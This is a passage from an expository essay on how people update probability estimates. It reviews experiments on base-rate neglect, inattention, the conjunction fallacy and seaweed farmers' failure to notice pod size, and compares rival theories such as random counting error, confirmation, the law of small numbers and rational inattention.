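Esponda and colleagues used a simple learning model to separate confidence from inattention:

final estimate = w × first estimate + (1 − w) × observed share of successes

w = η / (η + σn)

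Here n is the number of positive tests a person has seen, η (eta) is how firmly they hold their first estimate, and σ is the fraction of the evidence they take in. For positive tests, η was 4.2 in the informed group and 2.2 in the uninformed group, and σ was 0.10 and 0.18, respectively.

A typical participant saw 59 positive tests. For the informed group, w is therefore 4.2/(4.2 + 5.9), or 0.42, and the final estimate is 0.42 × 64 + 0.58 × 41, or about 51%. The same calculation gives 44% for the uninformed group. If the informed group had kept its confidence but paid only as much attention as the uninformed group, its estimate would have been about 47%. Inattention explains roughly half of the gap, and confidence the rest. This split assumes that people with the running summary took in all the evidence, which they may not have done.

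### A vote that looks like a gamble

If confidence in a wrong answer stops people learning, the same should happen with other mistakes. Esponda and colleagues tested this with a problem in which a participant and a computer each vote for one of two options. Option 1 pays $6. Option 2 pays $10 if a random number from 1 to 100 is above 60, and nothing otherwise. Option 2 takes effect only if both vote for it. The computer knows the number and votes for option 2 only when that option would pay $10.

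Voting for option 2 is therefore safe, because it pays $10 when the computer has also chosen option 2 and $6 when it has not. Most people still voted for option 1 at first, presumably because they saw a choice between a sure payment and a gamble. They had not considered that their vote for option 2 matters only when the computer has chosen it too.

By the last of 99 rounds, 57% of people who knew the payments and the computer's rule voted for option 2, compared with 75% of those who had to learn from the payments they saw. When Esponda and colleagues described the same options in a deliberately complicated way, the share of informed people voting for option 2 rose to 70%. The complexity seems to have helped by making people less sure of their first answer, whereas in Enke's experiment with hidden numbers it increased neglect.

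### Eighteen years of seaweed

People can also fail to learn from their own work. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. These farmers cut seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them about five weeks later. The 489 farmers surveyed had done this for 18 years on average. Almost all could say how far apart their lines were, but 86% could not say how large their pods were.

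Pod size varied widely within each farm, so every harvest contained evidence about which size grew best. But a farmer who thinks size is unimportant has no reason to track it, and so never sees the evidence that it matters. In Hanna and colleagues' model, this inattention can last indefinitely and lead to large losses, even when paying attention would take little effort.

The researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 farmers, they sorted each farmer's usual pods into small, medium and large and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted a wider range of sizes. The farmers helped, and saw both the planting in the water and the harvest.

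The researchers estimated that the typical farmer in the first group could raise income by 7% by always using the best of the three sizes, and the typical farmer in the second group by 38%. They predicted these gains from the trial harvests and did not measure the farmers' later incomes. The spacing between pods, which farmers did notice, was already close to the best of the distances tested.

After the trials, farmers did not significantly change their methods compared with a control group. The researchers then gave each farmer a table showing the returns from each pod size on his own plot and explained which size had done best. Two months later, the trial and table had raised the share who reported changing a technique by an estimated 16 percentage points relative to the control group, where 11% reported a change. Pods, which originally averaged 106 grams, were about 7 grams heavier relative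 to the control group.

The evidence for the change in pod size is modest. The 7-gram estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level in a stricter analysis. The change between the visits before and after the table is statistically clearer. It is hard to tell whether the table worked by making farmers notice pod size or by telling them what to do. Hanna and colleagues point out that only about 10% of the farmers had said they would change their methods on advice from the government or a charity, while about 40% would do so because of results from other plots. This makes it less likely that the farmers were just following instructions, but a summary without a recommendation would have been a better test.

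### A reason for false positives

A prompt can also work by explaining a number that people tend to ignore. In 2007 the cognitive scientists Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people reason about probability by picturing what causes what. Cancer causes positive mammograms, so people can easily use the share of cancer patients who test positive. But they do not know how to use a false-positive rate when they are given no cause for the false positives.

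Krynski and Tenenbaum tested this with a problem in which 1% of women have breast cancer and 80% of those women test positive. In the standard version, 15% of women without cancer also test positive. In the other version, 30% of women have a harmless cyst, and half of those women test positive. In both versions, a woman who tests positive has about a 5% chance of having cancer.

McNair and Feeney (2014), in *When does information about causal structure improve statistical reasoning?*, report that mentioning cysts raised the share of correct answers from roughly 15% to 45%. Base-rate neglect fell from about 30% of answers to under 10%. But the version that mentioned cysts also stated how common this alternative cause was, so the extra number may have helped as well as the explanation.

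McNair and Feeney therefore gave everyone the same numbers and varied only whether the problem named a cause for the false positives. In their first experiment, 64 people solved these problems while remembering patterns of dots. Naming a cause cut base-rate neglect from 46% to 24% of answers but did not increase correct answers. A follow-up with 40 people found no effects.

The benefit returned when McNair and Feeney dropped the memory task. Among people who had to produce their own answer, 24% came within five percentage points of the right one when the problem named a cause, compared with 11% when it did not. For exact answers, the figures were 4% and 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit also appeared in a third experiment, which included Krynski and Tenenbaum's own problem, but again there were fewer correct answers than in Krynski and Tenenbaum's original study.

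The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) still cites the cyst result as a sign that people do badly on such problems partly because the standard wording lacks a coherent causal story. That seems right, since naming a cause makes people less likely to ignore the base rate, but most still cannot produce the correct number.

Naming a cause can also change what people ought to believe. If a cyst caused a false positive, a second mammogram will probably be wrong too, whereas a random error will probably not happen twice. Hayes, Hawkins and colleagues (2014), in *The role of causal models in multiple judgments under uncertainty*, found that people's estimates were more stable over several observations when false positives had a causal explanation, and that people treated unexplained statistics as random. People therefore seem to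 sensibly distinguish two problems that look identical when there is only one test.

### Imagining the ball before the draw

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, found that asking people to consider every possible result in advance made their judgements worse.

A computer chose one of two equally likely bags and drew a blue or orange ball from it. One group of participants saw the ball and then judged which bag it had come from. A second group answered before seeing the ball, once for a blue ball and once for an orange one. A third group also answered in advance, but for only one colour. Each group had 150 people, who solved ten problems with different bags.

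Those who saw the ball first were off by 7.2 percentage points on average. The error was 2.4 points larger for people who considered both colours in advance, and 4.0 points larger for people who considered only one. Only one of the 38 economists the researchers asked for predictions expected considering both colours to make people less accurate.

The main reason seems to be that imagined evidence has less force than evidence people have seen. Aina and colleagues measured this with the formula

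judged odds = (likelihood ratio)^α

where α (alpha) is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. It was about 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for those who imagined one colour. A ball that should multiply the odds by 4 therefore multiplied them by about 2.9 in the first group and 2.4 in the third. The third group took slightly longer over each answer than the first and found the task harder, so they were probably not just being careless. (Their answers did count for less, since they earned a fixed sum if the computer drew the other colour.)

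Comparing the two colours helped when the bags were mirror images, such as one with 70% blue balls and another with 30%. In that case, people who considered both colours were about as accurate as those who had seen the ball. The comparison did not help with other bags, partly because, according to Aina and colleagues, some people treated all bags as mirror images.

For example, suppose 30% of the balls in bag A and 95% of those in bag B are blue, and the rest are orange. If a blue ball is drawn, the probability that it came from bag A is 24%. If an orange ball is drawn, the probability is 93%. Someone who assumes that the two colours are equally strong evidence would work out 24% for blue and then answer 76% for orange. About 14% of the pairs of answers for bags of this kind followed this pattern, and they accounted for the whole increase in error as the bags became less symmetrical.

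The two bags were always equally likely, so this experiment does not show whether thinking ahead makes people neglect base rates. Esponda and colleagues asked their participants to answer for both test results in advance, which may have made all their groups somewhat less accurate. But this cannot explain the differences between the groups, because every group answered in advance.

### What should a prompt point to?

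The people in Aina and colleagues' experiment thought about more cases, but the extra case was usually not the one they needed. They needed to know how often the other bag would have produced a blue ball, and they could work that out from thinking about an orange ball only when the share of orange balls in one bag equaled the share of blue balls in the other.

The running summary and the farmers' table showed people the right comparison with the counting already done. Mentioning the cyst drew attention to healthy women who test positive, much as naming a second disease led people to ask how often it caused a rash. But people still had to do the arithmetic themselves, which may be why mentioning the cyst reduced neglect more reliably than it produced correct answers. A doctor who wants to avoid overrating a test would probably gain more from asking "How many of my patients who tested positive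 were healthy?" than from a general instruction to consider every possibility.

Telling people that they are wrong is different, because it doesn't identify the case they left out. In Esponda and colleagues' experiment, it worked about as well as the running summary, but participants then had 199 more rounds to find a better answer. Someone making a single decision would have no record of repeated rounds to consult.

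Even so, people may not learn the general rule. At the end of their main experiment, Esponda and colleagues summarised the outcomes for both original groups, and almost everyone reached nearly correct estimates. They then gave everyone a new problem with its statistics, 95 successes in 100 projects and a test that was right 85% of the time. Base-rate neglect reappeared in 25% of those who had known the statistics in the first problem and 47% of those who had not. Withholding the statistics had helped people find the right answer to the first problem, but it had also kept them from discovering that they used base rates incorrectly.

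## Which rival explanations fit the same evidence?

Several theories besides local thinking predict conjunction errors, base-rate neglect or overreaction. In some of them, people consider every case but make mistakes counting, doubt their own arithmetic, or judge the strength of the evidence instead of the probability of the hypothesis. The theories make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter rewords a problem, removes the evidence, or adds a comparison group that should not affect the answer.

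### Random error in counting

In *Surprisingly Rational*, the computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts propose that people follow probability theory but make random mistakes. Someone who wonders how often it rains counts the rainy days they remember, but misreads each day with a small probability *d*. On average, this gives:

average estimate = (1 − 2d) × true probability + d

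Suppose it rains on 20 of 100 days and *d* is 0.1. The person misreads two rainy days as dry and eight dry days as rainy, and so counts 26 rainy days. If it rains on 90 of the days, the person counts 82. Random mistakes therefore push estimates towards 50%. They also make the estimates for the parts of a category add up to more than the estimate for the whole, as in the data behind support theory, because the estimate for each part is pushed up separately.

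The same mistakes can produce the conjunction fallacy. The average estimate for "cold and windy" cannot exceed the average for "cold", but individual estimates vary, so people sometimes rate "cold and windy" as more likely than "cold". This should happen most often when the two probabilities are close, and never more than half the time.

Costello and Watts tested the theory with 83 people's estimates of the weather in Ireland. People broke the conjunction rule in 49% of cases. For each pair of events, the researchers also calculated

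P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

which should equal zero. Two of the terms are added and two subtracted, so the effects of random mistakes should cancel out. The average was 0.66 on a scale of 100 points. If people had used a different shortcut for each estimate, the four errors would have had to cancel by luck.

The results of the second experiment, with 66 people, fit the prediction less well. The same sum averaged −3.9, and another that should have been zero averaged +3.8. Costello and Watts combine the two into an average of −0.01, which makes the fit look better than it was. Their other evidence is that people whose estimates seemed noisier committed the fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57).

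Under the theory, at most 50% of people should choose the feminist bank teller, but 85% did. Costello and Watts blame confusing features of the original problem. In a later version of the theory, they assume that people make more mistakes about conjunctions because there are two things to check. Suppose Linda has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and an 8% chance of being a feminist bank teller. If the error rate *d* is 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the average estimates are 18% and 25%, so most people could judge the feminist bank teller more likely.

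Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, get the same averages without any misreading. In their theory, people recall or imagine a few cases and then allow for having so few. Someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut, which knocked it down, would be rash to conclude that every throw succeeds. The person therefore adds β (beta) imaginary successes and as many imaginary failures:

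estimate = (successes + β) / (throws + 2β)

With β at 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. On average, a person who samples eight cases gives the same answers as someone who misreads 10% of them, and a person who samples three gives the same answers as someone who misreads 20%. The Linda example would therefore have the same result if people considered eight cases for "bank teller" and only three for the conjunction. Zhu and colleagues consider the adjustment sensible because it makes estimates from small samples more accurate. The two theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day, and the average answers in two experiments fit the sampler's predictions better.

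Both theories explain why people commit the conjunction fallacy when judging imaginary aliens, for whom they have no stereotype. But local thinking doesn't obviously explain why people also commit it when one person might be a bank teller and a different person might be a feminist, since no single character fits that combination.

A pull towards 50% can't move an average estimate past 50%, so people should almost never rate the conjunction of two unlikely events above 50%. Only two of the 416 sets of estimates that Veloz and Sobetska collected had this pattern. But few researchers have looked for it, so its rarity is weak evidence for such a pull.

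### People who doubt their own answers

In another group of theories, people know they might be getting the problem wrong. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people how sure they were of their decisions. People who were less sure gave answers that varied less with the stated probabilities and stayed closer to an intermediate value. Enke and Graeber model the answer as a weighted average, as in the second stage of Ba and colleagues' model, but they average the correct answer and a default. The default is what a person would say before thinking about the problem, often 50:50, and it gets more weight when the person is less sure. Enke and Graeber use this idea to explain both conservatism and insensitivity to base rates.

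The results of the green ball problem are hard to explain as a drift towards 50%. The average answer was about what such a drift would produce, but hardly anyone gave that answer. The taxicab wording also moved the average past the correct answer, which no amount of drift towards 50% can explain.

People can also be unsure how strong evidence is. Lewis (2024), in *Learn From It*, reports research by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, who assume that people know which way to change their minds but not how far. Such people would treat all evidence as moderately strong, so they would overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. The researchers found this pattern in several settings, including laboratory experiments and sports betting markets. A drift towards 50:50 would produce a different pattern, because people would underreact to weak signals too.

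Selective attention can produce the same pattern. When Bordalo and colleagues strengthened the signal in the urn problem, more people ignored the base rate of 15% and fewer relied on it alone. That shift by itself would push the average towards overreaction, but the correct answer also rose from 29% to 61%, which made answering 15% a much larger mistake. Based on the published shares, the people who gave the base rate or the likelihood would together have pulled the average about two points too high with the weak signal and about four points too low with the strong one. Average overreaction or underreaction therefore can't show which theory is right, so researchers need to look at individual answers.

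### Judging the evidence instead of the probability

Evidence can support a hypothesis strongly and still leave it improbable. Philosophers call this support *confirmation*. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and one simple measure is the size of the rise:

confirmation = P(hypothesis given evidence) − P(hypothesis)

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggest that people who commit the conjunction fallacy are soundly judging confirmation, which is how much the evidence raises the probability of each option. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's invented population of 60 bank tellers and 60 social workers, learning that Linda was an activist lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 50% to 27%, but raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 16% to 18%. The description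 therefore supports only "feminist bank teller", even though that is still the less probable of the two.

In 2013, Katya Tentori and colleagues tested whether the conjunction fallacy depends on how probable the added detail is or on how strongly the evidence supports it. According to the chapter *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance. They then chose whether it was most probable that O. is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. People thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but the degree supports only the music lessons. Of those who committed the fallacy by choosing one of the two longer descriptions, 83% chose the one with music lessons.

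This is a serious problem for the theory of random error. Random mistakes should most often reverse the order of two nearly equal probabilities, such as those of "mountaineer" and "mountaineer who owns an umbrella", since almost everyone owns an umbrella. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, use recent experiments to challenge Costello and Watts's explanation of the conjunction fallacy. They add that even if random error did explain the fallacy, people's judgements would still be systematically biased.

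People also seem to be good at judging confirmation, or how much a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Tentori and colleagues asked 200 students at University College London dozens of personal questions, such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. Other students there then judged how probable each answer was for a male or a female student, and how much knowing the student's sex supported it. Their judgements of support were more accurate than their judgements of probability, and changed less when the students repeated the task a week or so later. The judgements of support also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgements.

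Later work is less favourable to the inductive confirmation explanation. Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, had 80 people judge probability and support in five stories, including those about Linda and the violinist. People who saw more support for the added detail gave that detail a higher probability, but were not significantly more likely to commit the conjunction fallacy. This is what we would expect if something else about the music lessons mattered in the 2013 experiments, though it does not directly contradict the 2013 result, which came from changing the detail within a story. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) suggests that relevance may have mattered, because music lessons, unlike umbrellas, are relevant to a conversation about a violinist, and the 2013 experiments did not control for this.

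### How confirmation differs from diagnosticity

Another common measure of confirmation is the logarithm of P(evidence given hypothesis) / P(evidence given not hypothesis). Tenenbaum and Griffiths used this ratio, called diagnosticity, in 2001 to define how representative evidence is of a hypothesis. In the confirmation account, the ratio directly shapes people's answers, whereas in Gennaioli and Shleifer's model it determines which scenarios come to mind, and people then compare how probable those scenarios are.

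The two accounts make different predictions about base rates. Jack's description supports "engineer" by the same ratio whether there are 30 engineers or 70, so someone who reports only that ratio, as the confirmation account proposes, should give the same answer in both cases. A local thinker's odds should rise by a factor of 5.44 when the number of engineers rises from 30 to 70. The odds people gave rose by a factor of about 1.2, which is much closer to the confirmation account's prediction of no change. That account also fits the 50% answers for Dick, whose description supports neither profession.

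The explanations also differ when people receive no evidence. Tentori and colleagues asked whether M. is more likely to be Swiss, Swiss and able to ski, or Swiss with a driving licence. Among people who committed the conjunction fallacy, 79% chose "Swiss and able to ski", although they thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a licence than to be able to ski. Being Swiss supports being able to ski, so the confirmation account can explain this result if one half of a conjunction can count as evidence for the other.

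Local thinking explains the skiing example less well. Skiing is distinctive of the Swiss, so a local thinker who hears "Swiss" should already picture a skier. "Swiss" and "Swiss and can ski" then bring the same people to mind, so the model predicts that people will judge them equally likely. The heart attack problem has the same structure, because "has had a heart attack" probably already brings an older man to mind. The 2010 model works best when the added detail contradicts the stereotype, as feminism does for bank tellers.

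The confirmation account predicts which statement people will prefer, but it has no rule for turning a sense of support into a probability such as 25% or 80%.

### A mistaken theory of chance

The economist Matthew Rabin published a model in 2002 of people who believe in the "law of small numbers", Kahneman and Tversky's ironic name for the idea that even short series should match their source. The people in Rabin's model reason correctly from the false assumption that coin flips are like balls drawn from a small urn without replacement, so that each head leaves fewer heads for later.

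Suppose the imaginary urn has ten heads and ten tails. After one head, the chance of another seems to be 9/19, or 47%. A person comparing HHHHHH with a particular balanced series would multiply such fractions and give HHHHHH a probability of 23%. Among Bordalo and colleagues' participants who did not answer 50:50, the average was 25%. When HH is compared with TH, the urn model gives HH a probability of 47%, and the average answer was 44%. The urn model's predictions are closer to these averages than the feature model's, which are 5% for HHHHHH and 33% for HH. However, the urn's size is only an example, and a different size would fit less well.

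The same belief makes people overreact when they don't know how likely each outcome is. Suppose an average fund manager has a good year half of the time and a skilled one 80% of the time. Six good years in a row should multiply the odds that a manager is skilled by about 17. Now suppose someone imagines each manager's years being drawn from an urn of 20, without replacement. They expect an average manager's good years to start running out, so they multiply the odds by about 38. Rabin's model can therefore explain why people expect tails after a run of heads but expect a successful manager to keep succeeding.

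The theory explains little about a single draw, and someone who holds it should solve the green ball problem correctly. It also doesn't explain why fewer people committed the gambler's fallacy when asked only about the last flip after five heads.

### Attention as a budget

Economists have long studied people who ration their attention sensibly, an approach called *rational inattention* that Enke traces to work by Sims in 1998 and 2003. Such people choose the amount of attention *m* that maximises:

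benefit of a more accurate answer(m) − cost of attention(m)

The urn problem with a base rate of 15% shows how this might work. Suppose a person has time to use only one number. With the weaker signal, the person should use the base rate, which is 14 percentage points from the correct answer, because the likelihood is 41 points away. With the stronger signal, the person should use the likelihood, which is 29 points away, because the base rate is 46 points away. People's answers shifted in this direction. Contrast predicts the same shift, so this experiment cannot show whether people choose what to notice or whether features of the problem determine what they notice.

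Changes in wording are a better test. People with a fixed amount of attention should divide it the same way in the taxicab and urn problems, unless one wording makes a number harder to use, but they did not. If people ration attention sensibly, their choices should also respond to rewards. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stood to gain more chose the better option more consistently, but 65% of the players in the die game chose the worse sequence with $25 at stake.

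The seaweed farmers are harder to classify, because their mistake may come from a false belief about pod size rather than from how they allocated their limited attention.

### Judgement as recognition

Kahana and colleagues object that diagnostic expectations, the forecasting version of the θ formula, are "ad hoc", because economists chose the formula to fit the distortion that they wanted to explain. They propose that people judge probability in the way they recognise a familiar pair of words, by sensing whether two things belong together. Each experience leaves a trace of its context, and two things match well if they bring back the same contexts:

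match of h and d = P(h and d) / √[P(h) × P(d)]

In the experiment with 10 orange numbers, 15 blue numbers and 25 blue words, "orange" matches "number" with a strength of 10/√(10 × 25), or 0.63. "Blue" appears 40 times, so its match is only 15/√(40 × 25), or 0.47, and a number wrongly seems more likely to be orange than blue. When grey shapes replace the blue words, the match for blue rises to 0.77, and blue correctly seems more likely.

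The formula implies that people give base rates half their proper weight. Suppose there are 7 computer scientists for every 20 humanities students, and that all of the computer scientists but only half of the humanities students resemble Tom W. Then 10 humanities students fit the sketch, compared with 7 computer scientists. But dividing by the square root of each field's size gives 7/√7 = 2.6 for computer science and 10/√20 = 2.2 for the humanities, so computer science seems more likely. If we treat the ratio of two matches as odds, the change in base rates in the engineers and lawyers experiment should have multiplied the odds by √5.44, or 2.3. This is closer to the actual figure of 1.2 than the 5.44 predicted by Bayes' rule, but still too high.

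The theory also explains some conjunction errors. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's characters, Bill, sounds like an accountant and nothing like a jazz player. The word "accountant" reminds people of contexts that fit Bill, so "an accountant who plays jazz" matches him better than "plays jazz" does.

Kahana and colleagues' model has an advantage over Bordalo and colleagues' memory model because its square root replaces a parameter that Bordalo and colleagues had to estimate from the data. Kahana and colleagues still need a parameter for random variation between people, and the fit is uneven. Their estimate implies that 44% of people should have chosen orange with the grey shapes, but only 31% did. It was fair to call the θ formula ad hoc when it was proposed on its own, but that criticism is weaker now that Bordalo and colleagues derive it from similarity and interference. Both sides explain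 the effect of the comparison group by competition in memory, and disagree mainly about how that competition works.

### Where the theories disagree

The table shows whether each theory, in the form described here, can produce four of the findings.

| Theory | Answers cluster at 25% and 80% | New wording changes answers | Conjunction errors with no evidence given | Blue words make orange numbers seem common |
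|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective recall | No | If it brings other cases to mind | Some | Yes |
| Attention to features | Yes | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| Random error | No | No | Yes, but for the wrong details | No |
| Doubt about one's answer | No | Only by changing the doubt or the default | Not covered | No |
| Confirmation | Only at 80% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small numbers | No | No | No | No |
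| Optimal attention | Yes | No | Not covered | No |
| Recognition | No | No | Not covered | Yes |

Random error explains the results for the blue words less well than the table suggests. A person who misread some of the words as numbers would count extra blue numbers, so blue should seem more common, but people underestimated how common it was.

The clusters at 25, 50 and 80 are strong evidence for selective attention, but people's preference for round numbers exaggerates them. All three are multiples of five, and in Costello and Watts's experiments, about 55% of answers were rounded to a multiple of five. Rounding alone would have produced clusters at 55 and 60, next to the correct answer of 57, so it can't explain why people were so far off. A version of the problem with a base rate of 23% and a witness who is right 81% of the time would show how much of each cluster is due to rounding.

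Many of these theories can be true at once. Ba and colleagues needed both a narrowed focus and random error to fit their data. A person might recall the wrong cases, count them carelessly and then hedge the answer. Confirmation and selective recall are harder to combine because they use the same ratio in different ways, but people may well use one in the Linda problem and the other in the Florida example. In a review of the field, Enke sorts the theories into five kinds of simplification and concludes that no model yet unites them.

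### Is the feature model too flexible?

Attention to features best explains why answers cluster and why wording changes them, but it also leaves researchers the most freedom, since they choose the features and have no formula for how prominent each one is. Each extra feature can add another answer that the model allows, so with enough features, some combination would give an answer close to almost any number between 0 and 100.

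The feature model is stricter about where answers can fall than a model of random error or doubt. For the green ball, it allows only four answers if people consider both urns (25%, 50%, 57% and 80%), and a fifth, 20%, if they forget urn B. These values follow from the numbers in the problem, so nobody can adjust them after seeing the data. A model of random error or doubt has a parameter that can move its predictions up or down, yet it still doesn't predict the clusters.

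The theory is much less specific about how many people give each answer. It can explain almost any change in those shares by appealing to prominence, as it did when HHHHHT and HHHHHH produced fewer errors than contrast implied. Researchers could remove most of this flexibility by measuring what one group of people notices in a new problem, then using those measurements to predict another group's answers before collecting them.
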